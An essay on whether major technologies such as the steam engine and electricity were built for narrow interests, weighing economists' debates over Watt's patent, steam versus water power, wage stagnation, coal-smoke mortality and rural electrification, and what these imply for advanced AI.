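# Is Advanced AI Built for the Advantage of a Few? The Historical Claim About Major Technologies and What It Predicts

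## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The narrow-interest claim is the view that people develop major technologies to benefit small groups rather than society as a whole. Its supporters cite inventions from the steam engine to the semiconductor, and they expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to follow the same pattern. The claim matters because it implies that if the builders of AI want an advantage over everyone else, they will concentrate power in their own hands and give little thought to the harm they do to others.

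Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The people who paid for and built the major technologies of the past did so to give a small group an advantage over others.
2. Companies and states are now pursuing advanced AI in the same way.
3. Developers who seek an advantage for themselves neglect externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision that caused them.
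4. AI makes the outcome worse than it was with earlier technologies, because it can concentrate power: a few people could come to decide matters that affect everyone, with little that others can do to stop them.

These steps lead to the forecast that AI's builders will concentrate power and neglect harm to everyone else. The steps do not all depend on one another. Someone could establish step 2 by looking at AI companies directly, without any history, and step 4 could hold even for a developer with generous intentions. Step 3 is a general statement about incentives, and it fails wherever a developer has to pay for the harm. The history is also in some tension with step 4, because the more AI differs from steam engines and microchips in what it lets its owners do, the less we can learn about AI from their record.

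### Four meanings of "serves narrow interests"

People who say that a technology serves narrow interests may mean that a small group developed it to get ahead, or that a small group controls who uses it and on what terms. Or they may mean that the benefits stay with a few people, or that the harm falls on people who had no say.

British textile machinery shows that a technology built with a narrow motive can be compatible with broad gains, though much later and far away. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Viswanath, in *Why the Power of Technology Rarely Goes to the People*, that the industrialists behind it were preoccupied with making money and had little sympathy for the people below them. British workers waited decades for a share of the gains. Yet later versions of the same machines filled China's garment factories while wages there were soaring, as the economics blogger Noah Smith points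 out in *Book review* (2024), and incomes in Bangladesh, which relies on the same trade, have tripled since 1990. The machines were hardly the only cause of that rise.

Some other terms recur throughout the debate.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technology | A technology used across most of the economy that keeps improving and prompts further inventions | Electricity lit homes, drove factory machines and later made computers possible. |
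| Transformative AI | AI whose effects on society would be at least as large as those of the Industrial Revolution | A system that did nearly all research and office work more cheaply than people would qualify. |
| Externality | A cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it | A power station's owner sells the electricity while the neighbours breathe the smoke. |
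| Captured share | The fraction of an innovation's total value that its developers keep as profit | If a drug is worth $100 million in all and its maker's profit is $10 million, the captured share is 10 percent. |
| Diffusion | The spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy and the world | Power looms went from British mills to factories in Asia. |
| Concentration of power | A situation in which a few people can decide matters that affect everyone, with little that others can do to stop them | A monarch who commands the army and appoints the judges can set a tax that nobody is able to refuse. |
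| Countervailing power | The ability of workers, voters, courts, rivals or states to make a technology's owners share gains or reduce harm | A union that can stop a factory can make its owners train workers for the new machines. |
| Encompassing interest | The stake in general welfare that a group has because it bears a large part of society's gains and losses | A ruler who lives on a tax on every harvest loses income when harvests fail. |
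| AI race | Competition in which developers or states gain by reaching a level of AI before their rivals | Two companies each cut short their safety tests because each expects the other to release first. |
| Frontier developer | A company that trains AI models among the most capable in existence | OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is one. |
| Open-weight model | An AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run | A hospital with its own copy can keep using it after the developer loses interest. |

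### Vinge: a ban only changes who gets there first

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) gave a blunt version of step 2 in *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected machines or enhanced humans of greater-than-human intelligence to appear between 2005 and 2030. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage that rivals want too much to pass up, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first." He thought governments would press on even if they all understood the danger and were in deadly fear of it. If he is right, neither law nor custom can hold automation back. Vinge applied the same reasoning to safety measures. Rules strict enough to bind a superhuman mind would also make it less able than an unbound one, so competition would favour the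 more dangerous design.

This argument requires only rivalry, not greed, since each party can dislike the whole enterprise and still fear coming second. Vinge thought that a machine of this kind would not be anyone's tool, and he listed human extinction among the possible results, so the group that races for an advantage may not get to keep it. His argument therefore differs from the narrow-interest claim, which assumes that the builders profit.

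Vinge argued the point about competition without citing cases, but it can still be tested. A technology that states held back for decades despite a large competitive advantage would count against it. Vinge also did not treat the outcome as entirely inevitable, because people still set the "initial conditions" and can make a less hostile outcome more likely. But as with starting an avalanche, it may be unclear which push is the right one.

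### Acemoglu and Johnson: gains go to the powerful unless others force them to share

The best-known historical version comes from Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in their book *Power and Progress* (2023). They dispute what they call the productivity bandwagon, the belief that better technology sooner or later raises everyone's wages. They accept that it can under two conditions, which are quoted in a review from the Independent Institute. The technology has to raise what an additional worker contributes to output (marginal productivity), and workers need enough bargaining power to claim part of the increase. A machine that simply replaces workers doesn't meet the first condition, and a ban on trade unions removes the bargaining power needed for the second.

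Acemoglu and Johnson argue that whether the conditions hold depends on the interests and "vision" of powerful people, and on whether anyone can oppose them. Medieval nobles spent the surplus from better farming on cathedrals while peasants stayed close to starvation. In the United States after the Second World War, the gains spread much more widely. In their interview with Viswanath, Acemoglu and Johnson attribute this to a combination of machines that created new technical tasks, strong unions, a secure democracy and antitrust enforcement. Unions of the period insisted that employers train their members to run the machines, rather than fighting mechanisation.

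This thesis is weaker than step 1 of the argument, and people who cite the book to support that step tend to miss the difference. According to a summary from Acemoglu's research centre at MIT, new ways of organising production can either "serve the narrow interests of an elite" or become the basis of wide prosperity. A reviewer for the TLS (2024) likewise distinguishes between technologies that failed to deliver what their champions promised, those that enriched a few, and those that did great harm. Only enrichment of a few bears on the gain reading, while great harm belongs under cost.

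Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, the written version of a Nobel lecture, gives the thesis a formal shape. Society has two groups, rich owners of capital and ordinary workers, and output is

Y = A(α) · (K/α)^α · (eL/(1−α))^(1−α)

where K is capital, L the number of workers, e the effort each of them makes, and α the degree to which the chosen technology relies on capital. A(α) is overall productivity with that technology. Before any taking, capital owners receive the fraction α of output, so a more capital-intensive technology tilts income towards them. The rich can also take from workers in two ways. A flat tax per head leaves effort unchanged and merely moves money, which Acemoglu calls a move along the frontier of possible outcomes. Seizing a fraction of wages, through monopoly or coercion, makes people work less, and the whole frontier shifts inward.

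Some value of α below 1 gives the largest output. A ruling group with an efficient tax would do best to choose that technology and tax the proceeds. Without such a tax, the group may gain by choosing a technology with a higher α, which makes the economy poorer and the group richer. In the model, an elite may also block a productive technology because others would collect the gains (Acemoglu's term is "economic losers") or because the newly rich might unseat it ("political losers"). A list of famous inventions can't record this influence of narrow interests, because the blocked inventions never arrive.

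The framework allows two futures for AI. Excessive automation would pull the frontier in and hurt most workers, while tools that raise workers' productivity would push it out. Evidence has to settle which one occurs, but Acemoglu acknowledges that there is "very little work" on the politics of technology choices, and that the discussion of norms and ideology in *Power and Progress* has neither a formal model nor statistical evidence behind it. Acemoglu does cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980, but this does not explain why companies chose to automate.

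### The dispute over examples and over power

Smith accepts as close to a truism that people can use technology well or badly, but disputes the book's examples. The book lists Fritz Haber's work on artificial fertiliser among inventions that brought nothing like shared prosperity, because Haber and others used the same ideas to make chemical weapons. Smith replies that nitrogen fertiliser, by common estimates, sustains about half of the people alive. The book describes the Panama Canal as a colossal failure because its builders treated their workers brutally, but leaves out that Panamanians now live much better than their Central American neighbours. It praises Japanese firms for pairing automation with new tasks, though Japanese wages have fallen since the early 1990s. It credits Henry Ford with a more cooperative relationship with workers, though Ford hired thugs who shot at union organisers.

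Part of this disagreement comes from people reading the claim differently. The canal caused terrible losses and also brought good gains, and both can be true. The fertiliser example is harder to defend, because "shared prosperity" is a claim about gains, and about gains it is wrong. The evidence from Asian textiles is mixed. The same looms went with stagnant pay in one country and rising pay in another, which is roughly what Acemoglu and Johnson would predict if institutions matter. But China had no independent unions during its boom, so it is awkward evidence for the idea that workers need bargaining power.

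Smith also objects to the book's definition of "power" as the ability to achieve one's objectives, so that if two people want the same loaf, power determines who gets it. Smith argues that power defined this way can be used to explain any outcome, and so explains none, and that the definition puts a persuasive article in the same category as slavery. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2024) defends the book in *Dr. Pangloss's Panopticon*. Farrell concedes that Smith seems right on a couple of the historical details, including Ford's attitude to unions, but argues that Smith missed the central mechanism. In Farrell's account, wealth, office and social networks make some people systematically more likely to be heard. Those people then shape technology in ways that make them richer, which further increases their influence. Farrell's best evidence is a study by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and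 Suresh Naidu of American judges who attended free-market economics seminars funded by conservative foundations. The judges' decisions shifted afterwards, and so did those of their colleagues.

Two years later, in *The poverty of anti-tech thought* (2026), Smith still called the idea of power as persuasion unfalsifiable, and added that Americans embraced big technology companies because they liked the iPhone and Amazon. Smith granted that influence bought with money is a reasonable worry and could build on itself.

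The two disagree less than their tone suggests. Ash and colleagues could observe which judges had attended a seminar separately from how they later ruled, so their result might have come out the other way. Any test of control needs the same separation. Smith is right if a researcher infers power from the outcome, but the objection loses its force if the researcher identifies the powerful by wealth, votes or legal authority before looking at who got their way.

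### Can anyone steer invention?

Acemoglu and Johnson want society to redirect AI towards uses that help workers. Smith doubts that innovators have a "menu" to choose from, and finds no case in the book of a union or government pushing a company onto a different technological path for workers' sake. Demands for training, like those of the postwar unions, helped workers adapt to technology whose direction was already set. Experts also predict badly. Some thought AI would replace radiologists within a few years, but demand for radiologists rose. Smith would rather let innovation proceed and share the gains afterwards, for instance through wage subsidies funded by taxes on capital income.

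In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, a review of the book, the economist Joshua Gans finds its case for choice compelling, since companies adopt technology differently where labour has more power and still compete on world markets. But Gans rejects the assumptions that AI brings only small productivity gains ("so-so automation") and that the firms adopting it are short-sighted about what workers contribute. Gans noted that programmers with AI assistants were already as much as 50 percent more productive. AI has become far more capable since then, and "so-so" is no longer a fair description.

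*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) proposes nine policies to promote AI that makes human skills more valuable. In *wtf is pro worker ai* (2026), Gans objects that expertise commands a price partly because it is scarce, so a tool that spreads skills may lower the pay of people who already had them. Universal schooling did the same, yet it isn't called anti-worker. Since the effects of a technology are hard to foresee, Gans wants economists to identify the market failure before they recommend policies, as they did with fossil fuels, whose producers paid nothing for pollution. AEI's *The Mirage of "Pro-Worker AI" via Public Policy* (2026) gives the cash machine as an example of an effect that was hard to foresee. It seemed likely to eliminate bank tellers, but it made branches cheaper to run, and banks opened more of them.

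The paper that annoyed Gans, by Acemoglu and colleagues, does propose specific distortions of the sort he asks for. One is that some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, so a firm can profit by replacing them even when total output falls. Suppose a firm's net output is worth 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. If a machine cuts net output to 95 and the wage bill to 40, the owners receive 55. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at such highly paid tasks. They also blame a tax code that burdens hiring more heavily than software, the habits of AI companies whose business is selling automation, and the field's devotion to machines that exceed all human abilities. They acknowledge that they rely on anecdote and informal assessment for the overall claim that investment is going in the wrong direction.

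They compare an AI assistant that guides custodial workers with disabilities through their tasks with the app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. They guess that the technology is much the same and that the owners' intentions differ. They concede that they cannot say which design will win. Their best precedent for steering technology is a 2009 US law that paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalised those that did not. Adoption rose from about 10 percent to nearly all hospitals in under a decade. Governments can evidently speed up the use of a technology they have picked, but this example does not show whether they can pick one for its effect on workers.

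### What would count as evidence

Each reading needs its own test.

| Reading | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Contracts, letters and funding records show that backers wanted an edge over others | Backers gave away an advantage they could have kept, or paid for work that promised them none |
| Control | A small group set the terms of use, and those who tried to overrule it failed | Rivals copied the technology, or courts and legislatures overruled its owners |
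| Gain | Decades later the owners still held most of the value, and others were no better off than they would have been without it | The captured share was small, and wages or health improved far beyond the owners' circle |
| Cost | Outsiders bore harm that developers knew of or could have known of, and developers acted only under compulsion | Developers paid for the harm, or reduced it before anyone made them |

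The motive reading is the easiest to confirm and the least informative. Hardly anyone finances a difficult invention without hoping to gain from it, and the example of the looms shows that this hope tells us little about who eventually benefits. The gain reading can be tested only if it specifies a date, because the same machine can seem to benefit a few people after thirty years and many after two hundred. The cost reading requires evidence that the developers had some way of knowing about the harm, as well as evidence of the harm itself, because Step 3 is about neglect.

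Lists of examples are the usual evidence in this debate, but they prove little when the person making the argument chose them. Suppose historians agreed on fifty major technologies. Someone who wants ten that served narrow interests can find them whether the true number is twelve or forty-five, so the list doesn't help distinguish between those possibilities. Published histories show how much the selection matters. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, reviews *Power and Progress* alongside Verity Harding's *AI Needs You*, which draws on the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet. Harding concludes from those cases that democratic societies can shape a new technology, and gives particular attention to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. A list can also mislead if the meaning of the claim changes between entries, so that one invention is included because its inventor was greedy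 and another because it harmed people.

A fairer test sets the technologies, the interpretation of the claim and the date for judging outcomes before anyone looks at the results. It then compares what happened with what would probably have happened otherwise. General-purpose technologies are the obvious set to start with, but the set is biased because a technology is called general-purpose only if it spreads through the economy. This excludes technologies that their owners managed to keep to themselves.

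## Who wanted the steam engine, who gained and who paid

The steam engine comes first on most lists of technologies built for the few. It has also been around long enough for historians to study who had benefited after thirty years and after a hundred. Most of the evidence comes from Britain, where factories first ran on steam.

### Watt's patent and its price

Steam engines had pumped water out of British mines for more than half a century before James Watt improved them. In Thomas Newcomen's older design, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and atmospheric pressure pushed the piston into the partial vacuum. Every stroke chilled the cylinder, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot and the engine needed far less coal for the same work. He patented the idea in 1769, and in 1775 Parliament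 extended his rights to 1800.

Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, wanted to make money from the patent. Their usual fee for a pumping engine was one third of the value of the fuel it saved compared with a Newcomen engine. If an engine saved £300 of coal a year, its owner paid them £100 and kept £200. After 1800 the owner kept all £300. An engine that started work in 1790 and ran for thirty years would have saved £9,000, of which Boulton and Watt would have collected £1,000, or 11 percent. Their profit was smaller, because they had costs. So although they sought private gain and held a privilege granted by Parliament, they received a modest share of the savings. The other 89 percent, however, went first to mine owners rather than to the general public.

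The fee may also understate the patent's harm to everyone else, because a patent holder can block better designs. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine make this charge against Watt in *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*. They argue that his lawsuits set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two, and note that it helped to have a rich partner with strong connections in Parliament. Rivals had seen Boulton and Watt fight the engineer Jonathan Hornblower in court over his competing design, so they held back their own improvements until the patent expired. *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, also by Boldrin and Levine, reports that Britain installed about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades after it. It also reports that fuel efficiency changed little before 1800, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

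Selgin and Turner (2006), in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, replied that this account distorts the historical record. In a later article, *Strong Steam, Weak Patents, or the Myth of Watt's Innovation-Blocking Monopoly, Exploded* (2011), they accept that high-pressure engines appeared only after the patent expired, but attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too dangerous. They think the patent may even have sped up the engines' development, because Richard Trevithick revived high-pressure steam, which others considered obsolete, to invent around the patent. *Did James Watt's patent(s) really delay the industrial revolution?*, a chapter that draws on new archival material, describes Boulton and Watt as reluctant litigators who were "ultimately willing" to license their technology. They could still have obstructed others considerably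 before agreeing to do so.

The horsepower figures can't settle whether the patent caused a delay, because much else changed in Britain after 1800. Evidence from the cotton industry makes a delay of a decade or two look doubtful. British cotton mills had 84 Boulton and Watt engines and about a thousand water wheels in 1800, and steam did not overtake water there until some time between the mid-1820s and the late 1830s. If the patent had been the main obstacle, mill owners would probably have switched much sooner after it lapsed.

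### The engineers who published their results

Cornwall has no coal, so mine owners there had a strong reason to save fuel. They measured an engine by its "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise one foot on a bushel of coal. In 1793 seventeen Watt engines in Cornwall had an average duty of about 19.6 million. From 1811 the owners of the principal mines had Joel Lean, a mine captain, inspect their engines and publish the results every month. Lean's reports gave the load on each piston, the coal burned and the number of strokes, which a counter in a locked box recorded. Any engineer could see which designs worked best and copy them.

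Duty rose from around 20 million pounds in 1810 to as much as 90 million by 1840, far above what engines elsewhere achieved. In *Collective invention during the British Industrial revolution*, Nuvolari (2001) treats the Cornish engine as a case of collective invention, in which people in the same trade improve a technology by making their results public. The dates raise problems for both sides of the patent dispute. Duty hardly changed between 1793 and 1810, a period that covers both the patent's last years and the ten years after it expired. The large gains came once owners started to share what they knew.

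The Cornish owners had a financial reason to share their engine designs, since many investors held stakes in several mines and gained from a good design wherever it appeared. Their example is still evidence against the assumption that people who develop a technology for profit will try to keep it to themselves.

### Why mill owners gave up water

The engine became useful well beyond mining once it could turn a wheel and drive machinery. In 1784 Watt patented a version that did this and hoped to sell it to cotton mills, but many mill owners found coal too expensive. The Robinson brothers installed the first such engine in a cotton mill in 1786, but they complained about the fuel bill and went back to water power.

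Andreas Malm, a human ecologist at Lund University, has given the best-known explanation of why owners later switched to steam. Malm (2013) argues in *The Origins of Fossil Capital*, and at greater length in the book *Fossil Capital*, that they chose steam because it gave them more power over workers. Malm first rejects the more obvious explanations. Water was not scarce. A 1983 survey by Robert Gordon found that textile mills in 1838 used only 3.4 percent of the potential power of the Irwell, which runs through Manchester. Steam cost more than water, at £86 per unit of horsepower against £59 in one estimate for a cotton mill in 1840. Until the mid-1830s water wheels also gave a smoother motion, which mattered for the quality of the thread.

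The best streams for water power ran through thinly populated valleys, where a mill owner had to build a village, recruit people from the towns and persuade them to stay. This made strikes much more expensive for him. In 1824 Parliament repealed the Combination Laws, which had banned trade unions, and a wave of strikes followed. The Ashworth brothers, who ran water-powered mills near Bolton, dismissed the leaders of a strike in 1830 and then struggled to replace them. McConnel & Kennedy, a steam-powered firm in Manchester, boasted that it hired new people if its workers failed to appear by eight or nine on Monday morning.

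Rivers also froze, flooded and ran low. When this happened, mill owners had sent workers home and made them work extra hours later, on top of a normal day of twelve hours or more. The Factory Act of 1833 limited the hours of children and teenagers, and allowed water mills to add only half an hour a day to make up for lost time. After the Ten Hours Act of 1847, owners with steam engines could run them faster and get nearly the same output from a shorter day, but water mill owners couldn't do this when the river was low. Malm concludes that factory laws gradually drove water power out of use.

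*Limited waterpower contributed to rise of steam power in British "Cottonopolis"* offers a rival explanation based on geography. Jonell, Jones and colleagues (2024) combined detailed terrain and climate data with old maps of mill sites and factory returns from 1838. They agree with Malm about Britain as a whole, where no county used more than 14 percent of its available water power and most used less than 2 percent. But they calculate that textile mills around Manchester used about 40 percent of the Irwell's potential on average, over ten times Gordon's figure, and up to 153 percent on its most crowded tributaries. A figure above 100 percent means the wheels could not all have run at full power at once. Many mill owners in the area first bought steam engines to pump water back to their wheels.

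The new estimate is higher partly because Jonell and colleagues assume a drier climate and leave out moorland and land above 300 metres, where hardly anyone built mills. Leaving out the high ground is reasonable if the streams there were too small, but mill builders also avoided the hills because few workers lived there. To that extent, they are measuring a scarcity of water power near workers, which is Malm's point. They acknowledge that moving to better rivers would have cut owners off from skilled workers and markets, and that scarcity does not explain the switch to steam in other regions.

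Scotland offers a clearer test, because mills on the River Cart, west of Glasgow, used only 3 to 11 percent of the river's power. At Greenock, further down the Clyde, the engineer Robert Thom built a waterworks that supplied power at about one seventh of the cost of steam in Glasgow. Seven years after it opened, about thirty of its waterfalls had no tenant, while steam factories multiplied in Glasgow. Thom attributed this to Glasgow's position as a centre of trade with "a trained population ready for such Factories."

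Malm makes a good case that labour mattered more than fuel, but access to workers is not quite the same as control over them. In 1826 an anonymous spinner calculated that water saved £1 10s per horsepower, but that building a village and gathering workers cost more than that, so steam was cheaper overall. The evidence from strikes and working hours fits the stronger claim that owners wanted control. Probably both motives mattered, and an owner who wanted cheap, replaceable labour had little reason to separate them. In either case owners made the choice, and workers could influence it only through strikes and pressure on Parliament.

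### Sixty years of slow wages

The economic historian Robert Allen has measured the long wait for higher wages that Acemoglu and Johnson describe in *Power and Progress*. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) finds that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Over the whole 120 years, output per worker grew by about 177 percent and real wages by about 150 percent. In 1840 the industrial revolution would have seemed to have enriched a few. Workers had almost caught up by 1900, but few people lived long enough to experience both periods.

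| Period | Growth of output per worker, per year | Growth of real wages, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

During the pause, labour's share of national income fell from about 60 percent to around half, and profits' share rose from 20 percent to more than 40. By 1900 labour's share had recovered and most of the rise in profits' share remained, so in the long run landowners' share fell.

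Allen explains the pause with a model of growth in which only the owners of property save. New machines raise the return on capital, so profits rise and wages lag. Owners reinvest part of their profits until there is so much capital for each worker that an additional worker adds much more to output, and wages catch up. In this account the pause ends without strikes or votes, whereas Acemoglu and Johnson give much of the credit to workers' bargaining power. The difference matters for AI because AI might eliminate that power. Allen thinks that wars, bad harvests and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846, were incidental to the pause in what wages could buy, mainly because the model reproduces the pattern without them.

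None of these figures isolates the effect of steam, and the wage record reflects industrialisation as a whole. As late as 1830, steam engines supplied the British economy with only about as much power as water wheels did, so most of the pause came before steam became the dominant source of power.

### Why estimates of the pause differ

Allen's wage figures build on Charles Feinstein's work. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein adjusted earnings for unemployment, family size and the costs of town life, and concluded that an average working-class family's standard of living rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

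Gregory Clark, another economic historian, is far more optimistic about workers and more pessimistic about growth. In *The Condition of the Working Class in England, 1209-2004* (2005), he used the wages of building workers, and he has argued elsewhere that manual workers' real incomes grew much faster than output per person. He disagrees with others partly because he uses a different price index, in which the cost of living rose less, so the same pay bought more. The other reason is that he puts national income in 1801 higher than they do, which makes later growth look slower.

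Allen objects to both steps. *Pessimism preserved* combines the best components of Clark's and Feinstein's price indices into a new index, which comes out much closer to Feinstein's. Clark's figure for income in 1801 relies on rents that charities charged on new leases. New tenants paid more than old ones during wartime inflation, so those rents overstate the average. Allen adds that even Clark's own wage series shows a pause, though a milder one. Recalculations with newer output data also show wages lagging behind output per worker, but by much less than Allen found.

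Historians know what labourers earned in a day but seldom how many days they worked, and usually assume about 250 a year. In *Unreal Wages?* (2016), Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead used the pay of men hired by the year, plus the value of their board and lodging. Measured this way, real incomes grew continuously after 1650 and roughly kept pace with output per person, which casts doubt on the pause. If day labourers earned as much in a year as these men did, they must have worked about 325 days a year by the industrial period.

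That last number matters because a labourer who works 325 days a year instead of 250 at the same daily wage earns 30 percent more but loses 75 days of rest. Humphries and Weisdorf say they cannot tell whether workers chose the extra days to buy more goods or were forced to work them. Their method also assumes that workers could move freely between daily and yearly contracts. Many of the men hired by the year were farm servants, whose pay may be a poor guide to wages in a Manchester mill. Humphries and Weisdorf also compare their results with day wages from Clark, so they do not directly test the earnings figures that Allen took from Feinstein.

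Some optimistic estimates of how much the poor gained depend heavily on the assumed growth in income per person. Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living* reports that the poorest 65 percent of the population received 29 percent of income in 1760 and 25 percent in 1860. It concludes that their real income must have risen by over 70 percent, because income per person doubled. But another estimate puts the growth of output per person over that century at 73 percent, and Clark puts it at 29 percent. With the same income shares, the poorest 65 percent would then have gained about 49 percent or 11 percent.

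Historians disagree about how much workers gained before the middle of the nineteenth century. Even in Allen's series, wages grew faster than output after 1840, so the narrow-interest claim fails for the later period if it is about who gained. It holds up fairly well for the first sixty years, unless Humphries and Weisdorf are right about annual incomes. If they are, workers did gain in those years, but much of the gain came from working longer hours.

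### What coal smoke did to people's health

Wage figures don't measure the harm from coal smoke. No one measured air pollution systematically in nineteenth-century Britain, so the economist Walker Hanlon inferred it from how much coal factories burned in each district. He estimated this by combining census-style records of local industry with the amount of coal each industry typically used. The effect of smoke on deaths is hard to isolate because districts with many factories were also crowded and poor, and people there might have died young anyway.

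In *Coal Smoke and Mortality in an Early Industrial Economy*, Beach and Hanlon (2018) used wind direction to isolate the effect of coal smoke. A district downwind of heavy coal users receives their smoke without their factories or slums, so a higher death rate there suggests that the smoke is responsible. For 1851 to 1860, they found that an increase in coal use of one standard deviation (a measure of the typical difference between districts) raised infant mortality by 6 to 8 percent. Industrial coal explained about a third of the extra mortality in towns compared with the countryside. In a summary of the work, they estimate very roughly that the air in Britain's industrial cities was as dirty as in those of modern China and India.

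The harm grew over the century. Hanlon's *Pollution and Mortality in the 19th Century* attributes 30 to 40 percent of the link between population density and mortality to industrial pollution in the 1850s, and nearly 60 percent in 1900. The growth of industrial coal use after 1851 shortened life expectancy by at least 0.57 years. Hanlon values the lost life, as a one-time cost, at between a third and all of national output in 1900. The economic gain was much larger, because output per worker nearly doubled between 1840 and 1900 and the higher output came every year. But the estimate covers only deaths, and the infants who died had no share in the higher output.

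Not everyone considers the damage large. Economics Observatory's *What can we learn from the role of coal* describes a 1981 study by Jeffrey Williamson, who inferred that the smoke mattered little to workers because they moved to polluted towns without demanding much extra pay. On this view, rules against pollution would have hurt workers most, because they would have lost jobs. The inference holds only if people knew what the smoke did to them. Infants did not choose where to live, and most people could not have known the smoke's effect on infant deaths, which economists have only recently been able to separate from the effects of crowding and poverty.

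Factory owners could see the smoke, and some contemporaries suspected that it was dangerous. In the 1830s the mathematician Charles Babbage wrote that burning coal was filling the atmosphere with carbonic acid (carbon dioxide) and other gases "noxious to animal life." For smoke, then, the historical claim holds in one sense, because people outside the factories bore a harm that owners had some means of noticing and rarely paid for. Global warming is different because no mill owner could have planned for it. Britain produced more than 60 percent of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1850, but scientists did not explain the greenhouse effect until about a decade later.

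Smoke harmed other businesses too. *Coal Smoke, City Growth, and the Costs of the Industrial Revolution* (Hanlon, 2020) found that heavy industrial coal use substantially slowed the growth of employment and population in British cities between 1851 and 1911. Employers as a group would therefore have gained from cleaner air. But an owner who installed a better furnace paid its full price and received only a small part of the benefit, so it made sense for each owner to wait for the others.

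### Unions, votes and laws

Parliament legalised unions in 1824, restricted them again the next year, and gave them secure legal status only in 1871. The Reform Act of 1832 left most workers without a vote. Many working men in towns gained it in 1867 and many in the countryside in 1884, while women and the poorest men waited until 1918 or later. The 1833 Factory Act banned textile mills from employing children under nine, limited those up to 13 to eight hours a day, and provided for inspectors to enforce the rules. The 1847 Act brought in the ten-hour day for women and teenagers, and in practice for many of the men who worked beside them.

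These dates fit the view that bargaining power explains only part of the rise in wages. Real wages started to grow between 1830 and 1860, before most workers could vote and while unions were still legally weak, which favours Allen's explanation. They grew fastest after 1860, when more workers could vote and unions were legally stronger. The effect of bargaining power on hours and child labour is much clearer, since owners fought the factory laws for years and broke them when they could. The inspector Leonard Horner reported in 1840 that he found most violations at isolated mills on streams. The laws that protected workers from long hours also made water power less profitable, which encouraged owners to burn more coal.

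Laws against smoke did far less. An Act of 1853 required furnaces in London to consume their own smoke. The Public Health Act of 1875 extended similar duties to the rest of England, but only as far as was "practicable", and exempted the chimneys of private houses. The climatologist Frederick Brodie counted increasingly frequent foggy days in London until the late 1880s, then a decline. According to Hanlon, industrial pollution accounted for a larger part of the national link between population density and mortality in 1900 than in the 1850s. In 1956, four years after a London smog killed thousands of people, Parliament passed a Clean Air Act that covered household fires.

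## How electricity and semiconductors spread beyond their first owners

British workers encountered steam power mostly at work. Electricity came into people's homes, so it is easier to see who had it and who didn't yet. In the United States, most people in towns had it decades before most farmers did.

### Why power companies started with cities

Thomas Edison opened the country's first commercial central power station in New York's financial district in 1882. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*, he chose the site because many potential customers and investors were nearby. The station started with 59 customers and had more than 500 by 1884.

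Power companies stayed in the cities because lines were expensive and rarely paid for themselves when they served few customers. In *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification*, Lewis and Severnini (2017) quote a 1925 trade publication, which estimated that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three in the country. At $2,000 a mile, that is $10 to $40 for each city customer and about $670 for each rural customer. Factories were also attractive because they used a lot of power during the day, when homes used little, so a company that served both could run its generators for more of the day.

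Farmers who wanted a connection usually had to pay for the line themselves, at $2,000 to $3,000 a mile, and then paid more for their electricity than people in town. By 1930, 85 percent of non-farm households had electricity, but fewer than 10 percent of farms did. Farmers' access also varied widely by state. In 1935, 47.5 percent of farms in Washington had power, compared with 5.5 percent in Montana, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council.

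The power companies had some evidence that serving farms was unprofitable. In one 1920s trial, the industry's trade association built lines to 359 families and lost $8,000 on a $94,000 investment. A more hopeful trial ran from 1923 to 1928 near Red Wing, Minnesota, where farmers used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted. But the Red Wing farmers had free use of appliances and electrical machinery that few other farmers could afford to buy.

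### What the Rural Electrification Administration changed

President Franklin Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) in May 1935 to lend money for power lines. Its first head was Morris Cooke, an engineer whose study had found that rural lines could cost $300 to $1,500 a mile less than private utilities claimed. According to Asterisk's *How Co-ops Electrified America*, Cooke wanted to lend to the utilities on favourable terms if they charged farmers affordable rates, but they balked.

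*Rural Lines—USA*, the Rural Electrification Administration's own history, describes a letter from a committee of private utilities to the agency's head, Morris Cooke. The committee called rural electrification a social problem rather than an economic one, and claimed that almost every farm that needed power for serious work already had it. At the time, about nine farms in ten had no service from a power station. The committee still wanted the agency's loans for its members, but Cooke turned the proposal down and made his first four loans to three farmers' cooperatives and a town. In 1936 Congress gave public bodies and non-profit organisations preference for future loans.

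To get a loan, farmers had to set up a cooperative, sign up members at about $5 each, plan a route and show that they could repay the money over 25 years. The REA was likely to approve a line with three members per mile. *Flip the Switch* (Kitchens and Fishback, 2013) describes how private companies sent people to organising meetings to raise fears about what would happen if the cooperative defaulted, although members risked only their $5.

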